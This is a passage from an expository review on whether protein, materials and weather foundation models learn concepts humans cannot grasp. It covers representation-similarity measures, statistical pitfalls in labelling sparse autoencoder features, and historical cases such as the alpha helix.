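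A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average for *n* items, which is 0.4 here. They recommend shuffling the items in one model many times and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the original. With six molecules, one random shuffle in ten would score 0.83. With 50,000 molecules and *k* = 25, the average chance score is about 0.0005.

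The main study of scientific models uses a refinement called centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, or CKNNA. It considers only pairs that are neighbours in both models and weights each pair by how similar its members are:

align(*K*, *L*) = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = align(*K*, *L*) / √(align(*K*, *K*) × align(*L*, *L*))

Here *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of items *i* and *j* in one model, minus the average similarity, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the same for the other model. Because of the division, a model compared with itself scores 1.

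### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Many were interatomic potentials, networks that use the positions of a group of atoms to predict its energy and the forces on each atom. Others read molecules as strings of text, and the rest were protein models and general language models. The researchers gave the models tens of thousands of structures and recorded the output of each model's last hidden layer.

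On inorganic materials from the OMat24 dataset, models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best performer, UMA Medium. The Platonic hypothesis predicts this trend, but shared training data could also produce it. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, and other models trained on that dataset would probably both predict its energies more accurately and resemble UMA Medium more. Edamadaka and colleagues partly address this by showing that, within the Equiformer V2 family, larger and more accurate versions were more similar to UMA Medium than smaller ones trained on the same data.

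Training data still had a strong influence. The representations of an eSEN model trained on OMat24 were closer to those of an Equiformer trained on OMat24 than to those of another eSEN trained on different materials. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) similarly reports that a model's features remained strongly biased towards its original training after further training on new data.

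MACE-OFF was an exception to the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for small molecules, and note that the more typical Orb V3 does much better on a broader set of chemical tests. This explanation is plausible, but if researchers treat every accurate model that differs as not yet general, the convergence hypothesis becomes hard to refute.

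Models that take different kinds of input also had similar representations. Some models that take molecules as text aligned more closely with potentials that use three-dimensional positions than any pair of language and vision models did with each other in Huh and colleagues' work. This is partly because the small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, which the text largely determines. Even general language models aligned about as well as specialised chemical ones when given molecules in the standard text notation, but their representations were close to noise when they were given lists of atomic coordinates.

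Protein models agreed most. Sequence models matched structure models nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of different types did for small molecules. This suggests that sequence models learn a good deal about shape, as the work on residue contacts also found. However, two of the models, ESM3 and ProstT5, had learned from both sequences and structures, and the comparison includes each of them once for each kind of input. A protein's nearest neighbours are also likely to be its evolutionary relatives, which have similar sequences and shapes, so two models could score well just by recognising families. Researchers could test whether the models share anything finer by removing close relatives from the test set and recalculating the score.

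Some agreement between the potentials may also come from their shared inputs. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares two of them atom by atom and points out that both receive each atom's atomic number as input. Agreement that merely reflects the periodic table is therefore not learned convergence. For example, two models might place iron oxides together only because both received the atomic numbers of iron and oxygen.

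### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the models OMol25, a dataset of larger and more varied molecules that most of the materials models had never seen. To find out whether one model's representation contains the information in another's, they used a measure called information imbalance. For each structure, it takes the nearest neighbour in the first model and finds that neighbour's rank in the second:

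imbalance = 2 × average rank / number of structures

With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 0.02, which means that the first representation contains almost all the information in the second. An average rank of 25,000, the value expected by chance, gives a score of 1.

On familiar materials, weak models had high imbalances in both directions, so each represented the materials differently. On OMol25, almost all pairs of models had low imbalances, yet the models predicted energies poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all of them had collapsed onto much the same representation, which lacked information needed to describe these molecules. The models now grouped by architecture instead of training data. CKNNA was lower on OMol25 than on familiar materials, while measures of the overall layout were higher, so the models' representations were more alike in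 their coarse arrangement than in their local details.

Two models can therefore agree because both have found the structure of the data or because both have missed it. This favours the convergent hypothesis over a strong Platonic one, at least for 2025 models. Huh and colleagues could reply that their claim concerns where models are heading. Edamadaka and colleagues also expect more varied training data to help.

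Agreement between models can still be useful when researchers know which inputs are familiar. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that Li and Walsh mapped seven potentials onto a largely shared space and used a structure's distance from that space to flag unfamiliar structures. The review describes this as promising for screening but unproven as a measure of uncertainty.

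### Neighbours and distances

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis in vision and language is now disputed. Gröger and colleagues found that wider networks score higher on many similarity measures by chance alone. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. After they corrected for both effects, models still converged on which items are neighbours, but most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared.

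You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the important contrast is between relations and distances. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree and found that better models also shared more of these links. The agreement weakened when they required the links to have similar lengths as well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour score. They also traced part of Gröger and colleagues' result to how the correction handles the search over layers, and they considered it an open question whether overall layout converges.

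These problems are less likely to affect the 59-model study, because it used one layer per model and, for most comparisons, 50,000 structures. If models agree only on which inputs are neighbours, that would still be relevant to whether they share concepts, since two biologists can agree on which proteins are kinases while disagreeing about how similar any two of them are.

### Different goals and human instruments

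*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a colour camera to argue that learners with different senses can form different categories. It argues that different goals can have the same effect, using the example of two players who see the same grid of 36 black and white squares. A player rewarded for making the top half black and the bottom half white needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half", while a player rewarded for a white rim and a black centre needs "rim" and "centre".

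One commenter replied that weak or specialised systems will use different subsets of the natural abstractions, but that these subsets will overlap more as systems become more capable and general. For example, infrared light and radio waves became useful concepts once people could build detectors. On this account, the hypothesis would be refuted if highly capable systems with different goals failed to converge, but not if two transformers failed to converge after each learned only to continue orbits. Most scientific models are specialised too, so the same restriction weakens the support they can give the hypothesis.

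A broader objection, made in 2026, is that no network learns from the world directly. People choose what to measure and build their instruments according to their theories. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and curators keep the data they consider worth keeping. Adding datasets covers more of the world, but only as people measure it, so models may agree because they all learned from the same human selection. Physics also has no single description for them to converge on. Light behaves like rays at large scales and like waves at small ones, and explaining some patterns at the border requires concepts that belong to neither description.

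This objection is stronger for some models than for others. It is strong for the materials models because OMat24 contains no measurements. Its energies come from density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. Models that agree about these data may have learned the approximation as much as the behavior of real matter.

The objection is weaker for protein sequences. People choose which organisms to sequence, and this affects which protein families a model learns well. These choices limit the regularities a model can find, but they don't create them. A sequencing machine would output the same letters even if nobody had ever thought of a helix, and natural selection, not the instrument, makes touching residues coevolve.

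### Agreement with people

Edamadaka and colleagues compared models only with other models, so two networks would score just as highly if both grouped molecules by a property no chemist could grasp. Strong convergence might even make the worry about alien concepts more serious. If the world contains natural abstractions that people have not found, every sufficiently capable model would arrive at the same unfamiliar concepts, and switching models would not avoid them.

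Similarity scores also do not show what the members of a group have in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that occurs with two kinds of thing might represent the first, the second, or a category that includes both, and a correlation is not enough to determine which. The Evo 2 feature that is active on both prophages and CRISPR spacers is an example. Finding the same neighbours in a second model would not resolve the ambiguity.

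Researchers can compare vision networks with people directly, and the differences are systematic. Bosch and colleagues note that most image classifiers with standard training rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that better performance does not necessarily make a network more similar to the human brain. Networks trained on atomic positions may differ from people even more.

Researchers could make a similar comparison in chemistry by asking a panel of chemists which of a few hundred molecules are most alike, then calculating the neighbour score between the panel and each model. If the score rose as models improved, greater competence would be bringing them closer to people as well as to one another. If it levelled off while the models continued to converge, they would be coming to share distinctions that the chemists do not make.

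## How much of the finding comes from the method of search

Researchers have found most of the familiar concepts in scientific models either by comparing thousands of features with a catalogue of known categories or by asking a language model to name each feature. Both methods can identify familiar concepts in a network that has learned none, and can miss concepts that a network has learned.

When researchers test many places in a network or a brain, some will pass by chance unless the threshold allows for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how, in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random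 weights, where parts of the activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations this weak. But an untrained network can also contain a real pattern, which will beat chance however strict the test, so researchers also need to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

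In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. In the larger models, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

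This suggests where the scores come from. A random network still produces similar activations each time the same word occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and "active on the word *river*" is then an accurate explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each word's share of the feature's activity. Entropy tended to be low in the random networks, but in the trained ones it rose with depth as features became less tied to particular words. In a protein model, a feature active only on cysteine would have an entropy of 0, and one equally active on all twenty amino acids, 4.3 bits. The measure would need care, though, because a feature that detects one histidine in an enzyme's active site also has an entropy of 0.

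The same thing happens in protein models, but it weakens the findings less. Simon and Zou's shuffled version of ESM-2 lost all its matches to biological concepts but still had hundreds of features for individual amino acids. A feature for a single word often matches a concept, but a feature for a single amino acid is not enough to identify a kinase or a zinc finger. The result from text therefore casts doubt on average interpretability scores and on features for single amino acids, and much less on features for domains. The random copy of GraphCast likewise had daily and seasonal cycles, which were already in its inputs.

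Probes need the same comparison with untrained networks. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) reports that untrained protein networks did about as well as trained ones on several datasets of measured mutation effects. The variants in such a dataset differ at only a few positions, so a regression may need little more than the amino acid at each position.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.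 The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Adams and colleagues used TopK for ESM-2, and MacMillan and Ouellette used it for GraphCast.

Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common. If real dictionaries have the same bias, they favour familiar concepts, because curators have also had the most chance to notice common patterns. A concept that a protein model needs for only a few unusual families would probably not appear in the dictionary, whether or not people could understand it.

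Korznikov and colleagues then trained partly random dictionaries on real language models. In the version that did best, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries.

Partly random directions can still learn more than the term suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a real feature. In the main model Korznikov and colleagues studied, which has 2,304 numbers per activation, two unrelated directions would typically overlap by only 0.02. Dictionaries with completely random directions did worse, at 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. The scores can therefore distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one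 but not from a mediocre one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model to fold proteins and describe their functions, then trained dictionaries on its internal memory of each protein. Of the features, 13.7 per cent received a label from Swiss-Prot, compared with 1.1 per cent in an untrained dictionary of the same size. The gap is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the labelling rule, which required a feature to do better than the untrained dictionary. An untrained dictionary is also easier to beat than a partly random one, so training a partly random dictionary on ESM-2 and counting its matches would be a more demanding test.

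### Chance matches in a large catalogue

Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 concepts, which makes about 4.4 million pairs in each layer. Suppose that a meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any given concept. Its chance of matching at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁴³³ ≈ 0.35

About 3,600 of 10,240 meaningless features would then receive a name, more than the 2,548 matches that Simon and Zou found. They guard against this by requiring a match to hold in both halves of the protein set. If the halves were independent, each pairing of a feature with a concept would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing both tests, leaving about four chance matches in the whole layer. Close relatives in both halves make chance matches more likely, but they would have to raise the number from about four to thousands to explain the result.

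A fixed cut-off is also stricter for some labels than for others. If a label applies to a share *q* of the cases and an unrelated feature is active on a share *a*, the expected precision is *q*, the expected recall is *a*, and F1 is about 2*qa*/(*q* + *a*). This chance F1 is 0.01 if the label and the feature each cover 1 per cent of residues, but 0.5 if each covers half of the proteins. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for the rare label but no better than chance for the common one. Setlur and colleagues found a median chance F1 of about 0.5 when they scored labels that apply to whole proteins.

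A permutation test sets a separate threshold for each feature, based on how well the label scores on scrambled data. Setlur and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the residues on which an ESM-2 feature is active, using 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 residues, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists. They then shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times, recalculating the score each time, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features below 5 per cent.

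In the last layer, 94.5 per cent of features, more than nine thousand, passed the test for geometry. Passing shows only that a feature has some connection with the shape of the protein chain. Setlur and colleagues measured its strength by the area under the precision–recall curve, which here is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.01 for a random one. On proteins held back from training, about 92 per cent of the features that had passed scored below 0.3, and fewer than 2 per cent scored above 0.6. Shape is therefore a good description of perhaps a few hundred features in that layer.

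Even the figure for features that pass the shuffling test may be too high. Many features are active on runs of neighbouring residues, and the shape of the chain also changes gradually. Shuffling breaks up the runs, which makes the shuffled data easier to beat. Sliding the whole pattern of activity along the protein would keep the runs intact and give a fairer comparison.

When researchers pick the best of many features, they should compare it with the best feature from scrambled data. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that, in a language model, the largest difference in a feature's average activity between two sets of texts was 31.55. With shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and none of 200 shuffles reached the real value. *SeqMaestro* (2026) applies a similar test to DNA and RNA sequences with 100,000 shuffles, and also reports how many features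 would have passed by chance. Such a test would suit the Evo 2 features that Brixi and colleagues chose for their resemblance to helices and sheets.

Testing many interventions also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns against testing 512 interventions without one. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 26 would appear to work by chance even if none had a real effect.

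A match that survives all these checks may still be weak evidence of what the feature does in the network. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers named Pythia features after the words that tended to follow where the features were active. None of 16 deliberately meaningless features passed their test for a name. They then removed strongly matching features one at a time. For 45 per cent of these features, removal harmed the model's predictions of the named word more than its other predictions, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features. A strong match is therefore evidence that a feature is involved with a concept, but the removals did not support more than half of the names tested. Some of those features may still matter, because networks can often reach the same prediction another way when one feature is removed.

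### What an unmatched feature may be

Most features in protein models have no match in the Swiss-Prot database. Some are probably finer versions of known concepts. Setlur and colleagues found four features with the same label, for a domain that binds the fuel molecule ATP. One was active in the first and last thirds of a region of helices, another in the middle third, another on the stretches that connect this region to the next region of helices, and the fourth in that next region. In the model's fourth layer, geometry could distinguish 78 per cent of the features that shared a label.

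Other features may be products of the autoencoder. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), researchers trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Two numbers are enough to locate any point, but the autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by using many features, each for a short arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same "tiling" of curved structures in a language model. A protein model might represent how deeply a residue is buried as one smooth scale, and an autoencoder might divide that scale into a dozen features that match no annotation. The 2025 paper adds that tiling may take up features that could otherwise represent rarer things.

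One way to detect such artefacts is to retrain the autoencoder from a different starting point and see which features recur. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Boltz-1, a structure predictor similar to AlphaFold. They took the feature that best matched each known concept and checked whether it recurred in two other dictionaries. Amino acid features recurred in 56 per cent of cases, secondary structure features in 16 per cent and functional annotation features in 15 per cent. Four features for zinc binding and one for a kinase motif fell below the stability threshold, although database annotations supported all five. A feature that disappears on retraining may therefore still correspond to real biology.

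Gaps in the catalogue explain a further share. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in animals, plants and other complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding a motif by experiment takes a lot of work. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features that matched nothing in Swiss-Prot but were active in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that biologists have long known to attach sugars to other molecules. Because of such gaps, Lu and colleagues treat their match scores as lower bounds.

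Finally, an unmatched feature may represent something people have not discovered. Most discoveries would add a new case to a known category. For example, RumiFold predicted that a mouse protein called DORIP1 cuts other proteins, and the prediction depended mainly on a cysteine and a histidine that lie close together in the predicted fold. If experiments confirmed this, DORIP1 would be a new member of a known category, the proteases. A new category would require residues that behave alike in experiments for a reason nobody had suggested. The match rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so a low rate is weak evidence of alien abstractions.

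### Names written by language models

Language-model agents described all 16,384 features of ESMC and placed more than 98 per cent of them in eleven categories, such as structural motifs (3,096 features) and ligand-binding sites (2,984), according to the counts in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). Lu and colleagues trained a dictionary of the same size on an ESMC model of the same size, and only 21.3 per cent of its features met their rule for a database label. The two dictionaries come from different layers and training runs, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from how the researchers named the features.

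The examples of an alien abstraction would have something in common that nobody could describe. To find one, researchers need to test whether a feature is coherent without having to describe it. Jedryszek and Crook used such a test on features from Boltz-1. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein, four of which activated a given feature, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Its accuracy reached 50 per cent for 17 of the 141 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

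Claude's choices mostly depended on which amino acids were at the active positions. A simple rule based only on those amino acids was right in 36.3 per cent of 5,640 trials, compared with 34.3 per cent for Claude. Under this rule, 16 of the 17 features also passed. A feature whose examples shared a shape or a role, but not an amino acid, would probably fail. An unfamiliar abstraction would be even more likely to fail, because the judge would have to notice a similarity that people have no name for. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing odd ones out that have the same amino acid as the others, so that the judge has to use the context.

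The judge's settings also made a large difference. On features known to detect a single amino acid, Claude was right 17 per cent of the time when its answers were limited to 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and 97 per cent of the time when the limit was 512. A low pass rate can therefore reflect how researchers ran the test as much as what the network contains.

In a separate step, Claude wrote a description of each feature, and Jedryszek and Crook turned the descriptions of the 17 features into predictions and checked them against curated annotations. Every claim about amino acids passed this check, as expected, because Claude had seen which residues were active. Of the 16 claims about context, such as "zinc-binding", 11 passed.

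To test claims that a feature responds to a residue's context, the researchers compared the active residues only with other residues of the same kind. Suppose that 1 per cent of all residues bind zinc, but 10 per cent of cysteines do. A researcher might name a feature a zinc feature because its active residues bind zinc ten times as often as the average residue, even if it were active on cysteines at random. Compared with other cysteines, those residues would show no enrichment. The four zinc features in Boltz-1 were still enriched 6 to 13 times under this stricter comparison. Another feature was active on the histidine in 9 of the 23 His-Arg-Asp motifs in the data, 114 times the rate for histidines in general.

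Only 2 of 6 context claims held up for features that were at least weakly active on many occurrences of their amino acid, compared with 9 of 10 for features active in a narrower range of places. Claude seems to have supplied a biological role for some features that mainly detect an amino acid. The sample is small, and Jedryszek and Crook chose how common the features should be after an earlier sample produced no result.

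A model's descriptions of its own reasoning are not reliable either. RumiFold can write that a protein "binds zinc at Cys 14". When Lu and colleagues wiped the stored values for the residues named in such statements, the model still produced the same statement 93 per cent of the time.

### Patterns that no single direction contains

All these methods examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a concept that the network represents by a pattern across many positions. A display called the Gram lens shows such patterns without a dictionary. It subtracts the average activation from the activation of each residue, scales the result to length 1, and multiplies every pair:

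*G*ᵢⱼ = *ĥ*ᵢ · *ĥ*ⱼ

The result is a square image showing how similar each residue's activation is to every other residue's. A feature that switches on and off along the protein produces a grid of blocks, and a repeating pattern produces diagonal stripes.

In a 300-million-parameter ESMC model, long alpha helices produce stripes seven residues apart. The shape of the helix may explain this spacing. A helix has 3.6 residues per turn, so each residue faces about 100 degrees further round than the one before. If the model used two directions to represent the angle each residue faces as a point on a circle, the similarity between residues *d* places apart would be cos(100° × *d*).

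| Places apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | −0.17 | −0.94 | 0.50 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.50 | 0.94 |

If the model represented a helix as a pattern that rotates along the chain, rather than as one direction that is high wherever there is a helix, residues seven places apart (almost two full turns) would have nearly the same representation. An autoencoder processes each residue separately and its features cannot be negative, so it would need several features to capture this pattern, each active on one side of the helix. This could explain why Adams and colleagues found no general helix feature in ESM-2, although feature absorption could too.

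The evidence for this account is a few images judged by eye, and the clearest example was chosen for its clarity. Long helices that wind around one another tend to have a seven-residue repeat in their amino acids. Even an untrained network would produce stripes from such a repeat, because similar inputs produce similar activations. Making the same image from a copy of the model with shuffled weights would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

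The geometric method of Setlur and colleagues could describe one of these fragments well, since it covers 21 residues at once. But it would describe each fragment separately, without showing that they belong together. The shapes it uses also come mostly from AlphaFold, which learned from the same kind of evolutionary patterns as ESM-2, so some of the agreement may come from what both models learned.

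If helices do rotate in this way, a dictionary makes one familiar concept look like many unfamiliar fragments, so counting unmatched features overstates how unfamiliar the model's concepts are. The opposite error is also possible, because a dictionary could split an unfamiliar pattern that spans several directions into ordinary features with established biological names.

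## Whether the findings undercut the worry or sidestep it

The first two of the three premises in the argument for alien concepts still hold. A learner's concepts do depend on its data, though also on its design, and nothing in the studies suggests that people can perceive protein, genomic or physical data directly. Whether the findings undercut the worry therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that people can't understand concepts that depend on such data.

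Read strictly, premise 3 is a universal claim, so one good counterexample refutes it. The best candidate is residue contacts in ESM-2. The model learned from sequences alone, and its prediction for one residue depends strongly on the residues that touch it. Biologists were already calculating contacts from the same correlations. GraphCast's cyclone feature is another good counterexample, although people chose the quantities in the weather records. Evo 2's exon-boundary features are a weaker one because some of its training data marked where exons ended.

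Training a model on non-human data therefore doesn't guarantee that its concepts will be alien to humans. Those who hold the worry can still make the weaker claim that such data often produces *some* concepts people can't grasp, which is what most of them meant anyway.

### How people found the alpha helix

The history of the alpha helix helps explain why premise 3 fails. Nobody discovered the helix by seeing one. In the early 1930s William Astbury took X-ray photographs of wool and hair. Regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays into a pattern of spots, and the spacing of the atoms can be calculated from that pattern. Astbury found that something in hair repeated about every 5.1 ångströms, but he could not work out what it was.

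In 1950 Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz surveyed the ways a protein chain might coil and found none that fitted convincingly. They had assumed a whole number of residues per turn and had let the link between neighbouring residues twist. Linus Pauling knew from chemistry that this link is stiff, so the atoms around it lie flat. With Robert Corey and Herman Branson, he looked for helices that kept the links flat, used bond lengths and angles measured in small molecules, and allowed hydrogen bonds between turns. They published two candidates in 1951. One of them, the alpha helix, had about 3.7 residues per turn, close to the modern value of 3.6.

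Each residue in this helix lies about 1.5 ångströms further along than the one before. Perutz realised that hair should therefore produce an X-ray spot corresponding to that distance, and he soon found it in horsehair. The helix also implied a repeat of 5.4 ångströms, but Astbury's figure was 5.1. Pauling and Francis Crick each explained the difference by proposing that the helices in hair wind around one another. By 1960 Kendrew had a map of the protein myoglobin detailed enough to show alpha helices directly.

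People reached the helix through chemical reasoning and X-ray diffraction. ESM-2 learned features for it from sequences, which played almost no part in Pauling's argument. These two very different channels, neither of them a human sense, led to much the same category. The history also shows that a concept can be hard to find but easy to understand. Chemists took about twenty years to get from Astbury's photographs to the helix, but a student can now learn what it is in a few minutes.

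This kind of evidence has a selection effect, because a history of the concepts people have reached cannot include any that are beyond them. The helix shows that human concepts can extend beyond what the senses detect, but it leaves open McGinn's view that the mind has limits of its own.

### Learning a concept that people did not have

Cases in which people learned an unfamiliar concept from another kind of learner are better evidence about those limits. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses the dance a honeybee uses to show where to find nectar. Researchers needed years to decipher it, but anyone can now understand it from a short description. The post uses the example against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since people formed the concept only because some of them set out to understand bees. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that different learners will converge without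 trying, but it does not support premise 3, which is about what people could grasp with effort.

Chess provides a closer parallel to scientific models. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing only against itself. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond human play and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Earlier researchers had found correlates of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess engines. Chess systems can therefore contain both familiar and new concepts, and people can learn at least some of the new ones.

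Schut and colleagues looked for concepts they could teach, so their success does not show how many other concepts the grandmasters would have failed to learn. All four grandmasters had also won a world championship title of some kind, and a concept that only such players can learn may still meet the "great difficulty" half of the definition for everyone else.

### What a thousand matches can show

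The findings arguably sidestep the worry, because a search for categories that already have names will find any familiar concepts in the network, whatever else the network contains.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a protein model's dictionary has 10,240 features and that researchers consider three hypotheses about them:

| Hypothesis | Familiar features | Understandable features without a label | Features beyond human grasp | Matches found |
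|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 1,024 | 9,216 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Mostly alien | 1,024 | 0 | 9,216 | about 1,000 |
| Wholly alien | 0 | 0 | 10,240 | a few, by chance |

Suppose also that the researchers initially give each hypothesis a probability of one third. Finding about a thousand matches practically rules out the wholly alien network and leaves the other two at one half each. The probability that the network contains any alien features therefore falls from two thirds to one half. But the odds between the ordinary network and the mostly alien one stay the same, and a thousand matches in a second model of the same kind would not change them either.

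A list of matched features does not show what the unmatched features represent. Simon and Zou matched about a quarter of the features in their best layer, leaving most of the dictionary without labels. The findings therefore undercut the view that such networks cannot represent human concepts at all, but they do not address the more common view that some of a network's concepts are alien.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that researchers cannot fit a direction to a non-human concept, because they would first have to supply examples of it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, similarly observes that the variables SciNet learned for a pendulum were easy to identify only because physicists already knew which quantities to plot them against. If a network learned a variable that played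 the role in some new theory that spin plays in quantum mechanics, nobody would know what to plot it against.

### Measuring what the familiar features contribute

A more informative measurement would be the share of a model's predictive performance that its familiar features carry. Researchers could rebuild a layer's activations from the named features alone, run the remaining layers, and calculate

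share = (*L*₀ − *L*ₙ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ₙ is the loss with only the named features, and *L*₀ is the loss when every activation in the layer is replaced by the layer's average. If these were 2.4, 2.5 and 2.9, the named features would account for 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent, of the layer's contribution. Simon and Zou made a similar substitution but kept all the features, so their result does not measure this share.

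A high share would count against the worry, because the model would hardly need its unnamed features. Researchers would still have to check that a random set of features of the same size did worse, and that the unnamed features were not essential for a few unusual protein families, since an average could hide that.

A low share would be ambiguous, because ordinary chemistry that no database records would produce it as easily as alien abstractions would. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could try to teach people the unnamed features, much as Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts. They would show biologists examples on which a feature was active or inactive, give them feedback, and then ask them to predict its activity in new proteins. If a small network could learn the feature from the same examples but the biologists could not, even after long practice, the feature would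 be a serious candidate for an alien abstraction.

Particle physicists have come close to measuring this share. Boge describes a 2018 experiment by Chang and colleagues on a network that classified simulated particle collisions, some of which involved a hypothetical particle called the Z′. Physicists can calculate the mass of such a particle from the particles it decays into. To remove this information, Chang and colleagues gave less weight to collisions with more common masses. If one range of masses contained 400 collisions and the next contained 100, each collision in the fuller range received a quarter of the weight. This flattened the bump in the mass distribution that reveals the Z′.

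In one version of the simulated physics, the network then did no better than chance. In another, where the Z′ interacted unequally with particles and antiparticles, its accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered. One or two familiar quantities therefore accounted for all of the network's success.

This is stronger evidence against alien concepts than any list of matches, but it comes from an easy case, because the researchers had simulated the collisions and knew which quantities ought to distinguish them. Flattening the masses would also weaken any unfamiliar quantity that varied with mass.

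An earlier experiment by Baldi and colleagues, which Boge also describes, had a less reassuring result. Their deep network looked for simulated collisions involving a heavy Higgs boson. It did better with basic measurements, such as each particle's momentum across the beam, than with only the higher-level quantities that physicists derive from them. Using both helped only modestly more. The network had therefore found useful information that the derived quantities left out, though that information may be quite easy to understand.

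### Features that are useful but unfamiliar

Evidence from image recognition makes it harder still to blame alien concepts on alien data. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, reviews experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them while people notice little or no difference. The main experiment worked roughly as follows:

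1. *Alter the pictures.* The researchers changed, say, a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat. People still saw a dog.
2. *Keep the wrong labels.* They trained a second network only on altered pictures, with the dog labelled as a cat.
3. *Test on ordinary photographs.* The second network identified real cats, although every label in its training had looked wrong to a person.

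The alterations must have contained patterns that do distinguish cats from dogs, even though people don't see them. In another experiment, the researchers built a training set without these patterns. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs, so the patterns had contributed to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

One critic replied that the second network had merely picked up what the first had learned, since the first had determined the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that only the invisible patterns could have transmitted that information.

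These networks learned features that people don't use, even though they were trained on photographs that people took and labelled. Protein sequences can also produce features that people do use. The worry may be right about some networks, but the distance between a network's data and human senses is a poor guide to whether it applies.

Freiesleben speculates that there are probably more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. This is plausible if every pattern that helps with prediction counts as a concept, but a pattern people do not use may still be easy for them to understand. His example is a network that identifies sweaters by their texture. People understand texture, but they rely on shape because it is easier to see from a distance.

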